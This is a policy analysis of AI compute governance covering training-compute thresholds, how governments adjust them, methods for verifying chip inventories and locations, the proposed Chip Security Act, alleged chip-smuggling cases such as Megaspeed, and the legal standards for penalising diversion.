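Reasoning at run time further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models' answers by having the models write out long chains of reasoning before replying. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that rapid growth in compute used this way would derail governance based on training thresholds. A rough calculation supports his argument. A model with 37 billion active weights, like DeepSeek's V3, performs roughly 74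 billion operations for each token it writes. A million answers of 100,000 tokens each therefore take about 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is only 0.2% of the compute used to train the model, and none of it counts towards a training threshold.

Capacity lines such as the Remote Access Rule's handle this better, because they count chips whether a customer is training a model or running one, but distributed training is a greater problem for them. In November 2024 the American company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights on up to 14 machines of eight H100s each, spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the treaty draft's approval line, although no machine exceeded the 16-chip limit. Reaching the ban's threshold would have taken about 17 times as much computing. The slow links between the machines make a run of that size harder, but the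 method works and its users have good reason to improve it.

The usual defense of compute thresholds, which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that a threshold only has to pick out models for a closer look. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will take before it starts, and a cloud company can check the estimate's order of magnitude. Whether the model needs further controls depends on later tests of what it can do.

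The alternatives to training compute are also worse as a first step. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler consider a model's design hard to quantify and note that there is no standard way to measure the quality of its training data. A model's weights are easy to count, but their number gives a regulator little information beyond what training compute provides and is harder for outsiders to monitor. PauseAI's proposal includes models that developers expect to outperform GPT-4, but PauseAI admits that such abilities are hard to predict and the test may be hard to enforce.

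This reply deals well with needless reports, because the second look can clear a harmless model, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which never get a second look. It is also weaker where crossing the threshold has immediate consequences. Under the treaty draft, a run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal whatever the model can do. The Remote Access Rule is an intermediate case, because officials consider each application individually but the customer must wait for a decision.

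The second look can also be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. A model may answer every exam question about viruses and still give an amateur little help in a laboratory. Regulators should therefore expect some disputes even after a threshold has worked as intended.

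### Who moves the line

An agency can change a threshold fastest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the Remote Access Rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, with public comments to follow. It could change the 12 million figure just as quickly. But a new administration or a change of mind can also undo a threshold, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule, so a company planning a data centre that will take two years to build can't rely much on the number. BIS also receives objections from the people who must apply the threshold only after they have started doing so.

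The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold by delegated act, without repeating the full legislative process. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. This is slower than an American interim rule but harder to reverse on a whim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act contains no formula for the adjustment, so the Commission has to decide when to change the threshold and by how much.

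States that set a threshold together take even longer to change it. Miotti and Wasil propose a treaty whose members would meet at least once a year to review it. If training methods improve threefold each year, a threshold reviewed annually will be off by a factor of three by the next meeting. Heim and Koessler suggest reviews as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20% at the same rate, but dozens of governments probably could not agree on a new number six times a year. Scher and colleagues would give the decision to a small council, starting with only the United States and China, so that few governments need to agree. The other members would then have to accept a limit they had no part in setting.

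Automatic indexing changes a threshold without a new decision. BIS has done this by setting limits as shares, as in the H200 rule's cap on sales to China. Another such limit, in an August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, allowed certain vetted companies from allied countries to place no more than 25% of their total computing power outside those countries. A company with 400,000 H100s could have 100,000 of them elsewhere, and if it grew to a million it could have 250,000. The amount allowed rose with the company's size, with no need for updates and no upper bound. The Remote Access Rule removed the programme that included this limit.

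For training runs, a government could set the threshold at one tenth the size of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, so the workload would stay steady. But developers often keep the size of their largest runs secret, and the threshold would rise even if models far below it became dangerous. Indexing the threshold to improvements in training methods would fix the second problem, but estimates of those improvements vary so widely that officials would in effect be setting the number themselves when they chose one.

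A mixture of fixed and moving thresholds seems best. The threshold for a simple notice could stay low and fixed, but expire every year or two unless the agency justifies it again. The thresholds for reports and inspections could move with the size of the largest clusters, because their main purpose is to direct limited staff to the biggest sites.

Lowering any of these thresholds will be harder than raising it, because newly covered companies would object and need time to comply, whereas nobody has a similar reason to object to an increase. If BIS cut its threshold from 12 million TPP to 6 million, for example, operators renting between 379 and 758 H100s to Chinese companies would need licences for contracts that had been lawful without them.

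## Checking that the reports are true

Because a false report looks much like a true one, officials can catch it only by comparing it with evidence that the reporting company does not control, such as the seller's invoices, customs entries, satellite images or the chips themselves.

### What a report has to contain

If an operator in Johor declares "about 2,000 H100s", officials cannot tell whether another company declared the same chips last month. To be checkable, a report needs details that somebody else also holds:

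| Detail | Who else has it | What a comparison can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of chips and servers | Chip designer, server maker | The same chips declared at two sites |
| Model and quantity | Seller | A fast chip declared as a slower one |
| Owner and operator | Lender, landlord | A sale that nobody reported |
| Site address | Freight company, customs | Delivery to a different place |
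| Dates of arrival and departure | Freight company, customs | Chips listed after they have left |
| Largest customers | The customers themselves | Access by a restricted-country company |

The serial numbers matter most. They have to identify the chips as well as the servers, because someone can remove the chips and leave the server's case in the rack.

Nuclear inspectors combine such records in a simple sum, which works for chips too:

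unexplained difference = opening stock + arrivals − departures − stock found at the count

The IAEA calls this difference "material unaccounted for". A small difference is normal for uranium, because some of it sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. Chips come in whole units, so the difference should be zero once the paperwork is correct.

### When shipments and stock disagree

Imagine that the Johor operator opened last year with no stock. Its records at the end of the year look like this:

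| Record | Servers | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's shipments to the operator | 250 | 2,000 |
| Malaysian import entries | 240 | 1,920 |
| Operator's inventory on 31 December | 230 | 1,840 |

The gap between shipments and imports is harmless, because the seller shipped ten servers on 28 December and they cleared customs in January. Another ten servers entered Malaysia but are missing from the inventory. The operator has repair receipts for three and finds two more in a spare-parts store. Five servers, with 40 chips in total, are still unaccounted for.

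Officials then compare serial numbers and find that the operator bought eight of the 230 servers on site second-hand, not from this seller. Only 222 of the 240 imported servers are therefore in the racks. Another five are accounted for elsewhere, which leaves 13 missing. The earlier count showed only five missing because it included the eight second-hand servers.

The 13 servers hold 104 H100s, which is below the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 758. But a smuggler who took 13 servers from each of eight operators would have 832 H100s. An official looking at one operator's totals would have seen only a gap of five servers, which could be a clerical error.

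### Chip registries

A registry keeps this account for every chip, from the factory until someone destroys it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries as achievable in the near term and the analysis of customs data as possible now. Customs data are much coarser because the international customs code for integrated circuits covers every kind. An official can see that a country's chip imports have tripled, but not how many were H100s.

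Epoch AI's work suggests how much outsiders can find without a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, which left about 3.4 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. But it had identified which buildings house the chips for only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites and used public sources, so a government that could demand serial numbers should do much better, at least for new chips. For chips already sold, the government would depend on owners to report them.

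The main weakness of a registry is that its entries change only when someone reports a change. If a thief moves a server out of Johor, the server will still be listed there the next day. Other checks have to confirm that the chips are where the registry lists them.

### Site audits

Inspectors can visit a data centre without needing any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

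The inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of every one, but a sample is more likely to reveal a large diversion than a small one. If the Johor operator claims to have all 240 imported servers and 13 are gone, a random check of 40 has about a 91% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. If only one is gone, the chance falls to 17%.

Advance notice weakens an audit considerably. Chemical weapons inspectors give Schedule 2 sites 48 hours' notice. With that much warning, an operator could borrow servers from another site to replace missing ones, since thirteen H100 servers weigh about 1.7 tonnes and fit in one lorry. Unannounced visits prevent this, as do same-day visits to all of the operator's sites. Checking serial numbers also helps, but only if the inspector reads them electronically from the chips, because anyone can print a new label for the case.

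Officials should also be able to repeat a seller's count of its customer's chips. The seller's count is better than none, but the seller hopes to sell that customer more. Nvidia has promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said that Nvidia "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that is under investigation for suspected diversion and denies wrongdoing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The laboratory tests in the H200 rule are independent but take place before export, so they cannot show where the chips end up.

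### Locating a chip by signal delay

Computers can check a chip's location far more often than inspectors can visit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new request each time, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

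Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance in km = round trip in milliseconds × 100

For a landmark in Singapore and a chip supposedly in Johor, about 25 km away, the results would be:

| Round trip | Chip is within | Could it be in Hainan, about 2,000 km away? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | No |
| 5 ms | 500 km | No |
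| 15 ms | 1,500 km | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes |

A slow reply is not evidence of smuggling, because cables take detours and busy routers add delay. The chip that took 30 ms to reply may still be in Johor, so the server would query it again. A fast reply is much stronger evidence of a chip's location, because nobody can make light travel faster through the fibre. But radio and laser links through air or space are about one and a half times as fast as fibre, so a careful verifier would allow 150 km of distance per millisecond of round-trip time. At that rate, only a reply within about 13 ms would rule out Hainan.

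Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance from a landmark. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one building in Johor from another. It is barely accurate enough to show that a chip is in Hanoi rather than China, because the border is about 140 km away. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Several landmarks on different sides of the chip can narrow the area where it could be.

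*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the method would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that the method was the cheapest of the main options.

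The location check's weakest point is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. For example, a small computer in Johor could use it to sign the replies on time while the chip itself worked in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each question to Shenzhen, and the reply would arrive too late because the round trip takes at least 26 ms by fibre.

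A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s in Johor, the chips stay where they should be and pass the check.

### Attestation by the chip

The signed reply is a form of attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a key built in at the factory. The H100 can already do this, and it can also prove that its firmware, the basic software that controls it, is unaltered. These checks expose chips with false labels or tampered firmware. However, stolen keys can defeat them, and officials can't tell from a missing reply whether a chip is broken, disconnected for security reasons or in a smuggler's warehouse. If 1% of 100,000 legally held chips are offline on an ordinary day, officials have 1,000 missing replies to investigate in addition to those from smuggled chips.

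Attestation cannot yet verify how much training a chip has done. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, so a determined owner might alter them. It cites an estimate that tamper-resistant metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

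As an interim measure, Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting". The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, inspectors verify parts of it, and the operator shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A site with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 1.4 million H100-hours, even at the full 8-bit speed, so inspectors would have to verify about 84% of the site's hours to rule one out completely. They could repeat some of the declared work on another machine and compare the results, but both sides would have to trust that machine with the developer's secrets.

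### Why the electricity meter cannot count chips

The meter at a data centre measures the power that everything in the building uses. To turn that into a number of chips, an official has to guess how much goes on cooling, how hard the chips are working, which chips they are and what else is plugged in. For a site that draws 10 megawatts:

| Assumption | Chips |
|---|---|
| H100s at full load, cooling adds 20% | 6,400 |
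| H100s at full load, cooling adds 50% | 5,100 |
| H100s often idle, averaging 0.8 kW each, cooling adds 20% | 10,400 |
| H100s at full load, cooling adds 20%, half the power goes to ordinary servers | 3,200 |
| GB300s at full load, cooling adds 20% | 4,400, with the TPP of 16,600 H100s |

The same power reading could therefore come from anywhere between 3,200 and 16,600 H100-equivalents. This range assumes that each H100 draws 1.3 kW and each GB300 draws 1.9 kW, including its share of the server's power.

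Power data are more useful for detecting undeclared equipment than for confirming that declared chips are still there. The Johor operator's 2,000 H100s should draw no more than about 4 megawatts, even with inefficient cooling. If the meter shows 6 megawatts, something undeclared is running there. A reading of 1 megawatt is much less informative, since the chips may be gone or idle.

Officials will find it harder to identify a data centre from its power use if they do not already know about the site, because cold stores, telephone exchanges and bitcoin mines also draw a steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. An owner can also stay out of the utility's records by generating electricity on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study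 of how often power data alone would lead officials to mistake other work for AI training.

Software that also reads network traffic and chip activity does better. The same paper reports 95% accuracy at recognising AI training in tests where nobody was trying to hide it. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Even with 95% accuracy, it would produce many false alarms. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 customers were training models and the software was right 95% of the time about both groups, it would correctly flag 19 of the 20 but also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980.

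### Satellite and thermal images

A satellite can photograph a building without anyone's permission, but it sees only the outside. What gives a large data centre away is its cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten trace how that clue disappears as sites get smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
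| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are thin evidence for a precise limit, and they acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better. However, an owner who tries to hide a site can hide a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

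Thermal images measure the heat a building gives off. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a thermal image, like the meter, indicates at best how many megawatts the building uses. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but a government can refuse them entry to its airspace. Vibration and noise sensors might reveal an underground site, but someone has to suspect the site first and put the sensors nearby.

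A site at the Remote Access Rule's threshold draws about a tenth of the power at which Clymer's classifier could detect sites reliably, so checks on compliance with the rule have to rely on records, visits and responses from the chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks by law. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying that nobody has diverted them. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed version in June 2026. It covers the chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and related entries, provided that they are for data centres. The Commerce Department could accept any of these methods, or a combination:

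- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the Department considers reliable, if the chips stay under an American company's continuous control
- location checks through a landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that gives the Department "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

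The Department could require different methods for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company might sign a statement for its own site in Frankfurt, while a new operator in Johor might have to accept location checks.

The text requires audits to be "periodic" but sets no frequency, notice period or sample size. One announced count a year would apparently satisfy this wording, but would give the operator plenty of time to move chips between counts.

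The original bill before the U.S. Congress was stricter and would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to a year and added audits and certifications as alternatives. Huizenga's version keeps the one-year deadline for a final rule, with a report to Congress after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270. If the President signed it on 31 December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the proposed rule in September, and the final rule at the end of that year. Two years after enactment, the Department would have to consider stronger methods, and do so again each year for three more years.

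The Department could also keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current end-user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm a chip's location or shows signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs. A failed check would then be a new kind of reporting trigger.

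The text doesn't direct the Department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware, and the duties don't apply to chips inside the United States. The checks are cheaper and quicker to introduce without hardware changes, including on chips that customers already have, but the secret keys would be no safer than they are today.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July, Senator Banks's office reproduced a report that the Senate would add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By 11 November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included all three (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff,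 *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. Eastland reported in Bloomberg the next day that, according to unnamed sources, the three bills had changed very little and would go into the final defence package. The Act was therefore likely to become law, but by 4 December 2026 Congress had not released or passed the package.

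### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives both quotations.

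Foster's account is weak evidence by itself. He wants the bill to pass, he says that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and developers have already demonstrated such checks on H100s.

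Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does much of this checking. It collects data from customers' chips and can estimate their location, partly from network delays. Installation was optional when Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, so a smuggler could simply decline, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit. The software's cryptographic attestation works on the two newest generations of chips but not on the H100 and H200.

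Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. That is enough to show that tracking works for customers who cooperate. It doesn't show that tracking works against an owner who blocks the software or attacks the chip's key, so the association's "untested" seems fair for those cases. The trade associations want proof "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund replies that nobody can provide such proof without deploying the system. The Department could avoid this problem by starting with new chips in the countries where it considers diversion most likely, since the bill lets it vary the method by region.

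Another objection is that tracking could make the chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in sensitive American systems or disable them. It was criticising an earlier Senate bill that also directed officials to study ways of modifying the chips' functions. The risk is smaller under the June text, which does not call for a kill switch, but any software that responds to outside requests gives attackers something to probe. The objection would be much stronger against a bill Foster plans for next year, which would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects.

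### Malaysia's notices and disclosures

An importing country can collect records that the United States cannot. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips need a permit, and that companies must notify it at least 30 days in advance. It relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. Under that section, an exporter must notify the ministry when it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse the goods. An exporter that doesn't file can therefore claim it suspected nothing. Malaysia could remove that excuse by adding the chips to the list.

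The notice covers chips that leave the country, so it does not cover a Chinese company renting them in Johor. It also depends on the exporter to file it, which a smuggler who declares the chips as computer parts will not do. But when an honest exporter files, officials have a month to ask questions before the chips leave.

Malaysia plans a law on disclosing data centres' chip imports and electricity use. Together with the export notices, these disclosures would give the government most of the figures it needs for the kind of calculation nuclear inspectors use. Imports minus exports should equal the number of chips in the country, and electricity use would provide a rough check that they are running. If disclosed imports reached 50,000 chips and exporters had given notice of 2,000, officials should be able to find 48,000 in data centres, warehouses and repair shops. The law would work much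 better if it required serial numbers, because a second-hand purchase can offset a loss in the totals, as in the Johor example.

### Checks that need permission

Officials can start some checks as soon as an operator crosses a threshold. A computer can compare the serial numbers in a new report with those in every earlier one. It can also send location requests to the declared chips, if the seller made the location software a condition of sale. A government can order a satellite image without asking the operator or its host country. Privacy laws may restrict even the automatic checks, and Huizenga's text requires the Commerce Department to clarify how the rules would apply in countries that limit the transfer of data abroad.

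American officials have no authority to search a data centre in Malaysia, so they need the agreement of its government and normally of the operator. Since October 2022, BIS has put pressure on governments that refuse. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company it wanted to visit on its Unverified List, which restricts the company's trade, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. Electricity records belong to a local utility, and Malaysia's planned law would require data centres to disclose them to the Malaysian government, not the American one.

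In the United States, an owner can usually refuse a routine inspection until officials obtain a warrant. The Supreme Court decided this for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). Under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials first ask for consent to a routine inspection and, if the owner refuses, apply for an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. A reporting rule for American data centres could copy that procedure.

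Consent to inspections is easiest to get before the sale. A licence or contract can require the buyer to accept unannounced visits, keep the location software running and hand over inventories once its site passes a set size. Crossing the threshold would then start an inspection without a new negotiation, provided the host government had also agreed. Owners who bought their chips before such terms existed have made no such commitment, and officials have little leverage over them until they want to buy more.

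## Diversion, jurisdiction and penalties

Companies that US rules exclude can get access to advanced chips through unlicensed shipments or by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. Unlicensed shipments are plainly illegal under US law. Lawyers disagree about whether the rentals were illegal before November 2026, and estimates of diversion normally leave them out.

### How many chips have reached China

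Nobody has an exact count of smuggled AI chips, because a smuggled chip usually appears in official records as a lawful sale to another country. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied heavily on press reports of individual deals and had to judge how much of the trade those reports missed.

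At $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, 140,000 chips would cost about $4.4 billion. The Financial Times reported a similar rate for 2025, with at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entering China in about three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews. The agreement is only weak support for the two estimates, because both depend on deals that somebody talked about or advertised.

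Trade figures are weaker evidence of smuggling than they look. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from 8% to 22% after the US controls began. But Nvidia reported that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year. Many companies buy through a Singapore office and take delivery elsewhere, so billing addresses are a poor measure of smuggling. The 3.4 million chips that Epoch AI could not attribute to an owner are also poor evidence of it, since most probably belong to lawful small buyers.

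### Servers worth $2.5 billion

Court papers give firmer figures, though these are still allegations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of a US server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, posing as their final user. The defendants allegedly arranged to send many of these servers on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants are presumed innocent, and one is a fugitive.

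At $250,000 a server, $510 million would buy about 16,300 H100s, more than 20 times the Remote Access Rule's threshold. Newer chips cost more, so the real number may be lower. *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, describes the whole $2.5 billion as diverted, but the Department gives that figure for purchases. If the $510 million figure is right, this one scheme accounted for about half of what the Financial Times found over three months, which suggests that the newspaper's minimum was well below the true total.

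According to the indictment, the defendants and their partners prepared false records for the manufacturer's compliance staff and put thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse for its auditors. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Counting boxes and labels could not have exposed the replicas, but an inspector who switched on a few machines and tried to read the chips' identities electronically would have found no chips.

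The case also shows a weakness in relying on suppliers as gatekeepers. Customer checks depend on the seller wanting true answers, but prosecutors allege that a senior executive at the seller helped write false ones.

Other cases involve smaller quantities. In a second case from March 2026, the US Department of Justice alleges that two Americans and a Chinese national named Thai companies as the buyers of servers intended for China. Federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people in 2025 with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China illegally, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The prosecutors said 400 A100s had already reached China. Operation Gatekeeper, which the Department announced in December 2025, involved chips worth at least $160 million.

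By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations. If the allegations are true, these cases are a minimum count of detected smuggling. They exclude schemes that investigators have not found and many whose organisers never come within reach of an American court.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips within about two years. The company and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

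*Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba. If so, those chips stayed in Malaysia, and the legal question is whether Alibaba's use of them required a licence at the time.

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges.

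BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and it complies with US export controls (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Alibaba calls the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, Apex, "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips (Daily Sabah, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*).

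According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated national security warnings. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Department's handling of the case. Investigators sometimes delay a public listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025.

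Nvidia acted much faster than the government, though The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the joint statement does not explain why Nvidia stopped selling. A supplier can refuse a customer on suspicion alone, but the refusal binds only that supplier, and other sellers may not hear about it.

### Orders that stay below the line

Deliberate splitting is hard to prove even with complete records. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 740 H100s from each of three unconnected cloud companies. Each contract provides about 11.7 million TPP, just below the Remote Access Rule's threshold. The contracts would look the same whether the developer wanted to avoid the rule, get lower prices or have a backup in case one provider fails.

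Evidence of the developer's purpose has to come from elsewhere, such as an internal message or a withdrawn request for 2,220 chips that the developer replaced with three smaller requests. Those documents could be in three different countries. If the developer used separate companies for the contracts, investigators would also have to show who controlled them. Even then, there might be no violation, because the rule counts computing power at a single data centre or a linked group of them.

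American banking law handles splitting more directly. If a bank knows that several cash transactions in a day are by or for the same person, it must add them together and report a total above $10,000. Since 1986, it has also been an offence for customers to split cash transactions to avoid that report, even if the money is lawful.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had paid part of a casino debt with cheques he bought at several banks for less than $10,000 each. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the purchases was illegal, and they had not. Congress removed that requirement later that year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the customer knew about the reporting duty and split the cash to avoid it.

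Export law's general ban on acting with intent to evade the regulations might cover a developer that splits its rentals, but nobody has yet tested it against the new threshold. A specific offence like the banking one would make the law clearer, but those enforcing it would still lack two advantages that bank investigators have. Banks report to a single Treasury office and also file reports on suspicious transactions below $10,000, so officials can connect deposits at different banks. No office receives comparable reports from cloud companies. Bank customers are also usually in the United States, while a developer in Shanghai is beyond the reach of US authorities. A splitting offence for chips would therefore work mainly against sellers and cloud companies that knowingly helped.

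The banking offence has also been used against people whose money came from lawful sources. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found in 2017 that this was true of about nine in ten cases it sampled. A splitting offence for chips could create a similar problem. A small Chinese company that rents 700 H100s because it cannot get a licence for more is obeying the rule, and the offence would need to be worded to exclude it.

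### What the government must prove

Officials need different amounts of evidence for different penalties:

| Action | What officials must show |
|---|---|
| Addition to the Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is acting or may act against US security or foreign policy interests |
| Civil penalty | That a violation more likely than not occurred, including the seller's knowledge if the rule depends on it |
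| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt, that the person broke the rule wilfully |

To convict a seller under the Remote Access Rule, a prosecutor would have to prove that the seller knew the chips were going to a data centre that would serve restricted-country companies above the threshold. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the seller knew its conduct was unlawful, though courts generally do not require that it knew the exact regulation.

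"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a seller deliberately avoids the facts. The Supreme Court set a demanding test for such avoidance in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test criminal courts also use. The person must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps not to learn it, so carelessness is not enough.

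This standard can reward ignorance. Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter that sees no warning signs does not have to check a customer's statements unless another rule requires it. For example, two companies might sell servers to the same buyer. One asks only for a delivery address. The other investigates, and an employee writes a memo saying the buyer may be acting for a Chinese company, but a manager approves the sale anyway. If the servers end up in China, prosecutors can use the memo against the second company but have very little evidence against the first.

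The Remote Access Rule reduces that advantage for sales to foreign data centres, because sellers are no longer protected by having no records of the operator's customers. This matters most in civil cases, because in a criminal trial the jury could consider the missing records, but under *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the court could not instruct jurors to presume the required intent.

According to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company that learns of a prohibited use after delivery may have to notify BIS and seek authorisation. This may give sellers a reason not to monitor their customers, since those that do are more likely to acquire that duty. BIS could correct this by requiring a check every year, or by reliably reducing any penalty for sellers that find and report a problem.

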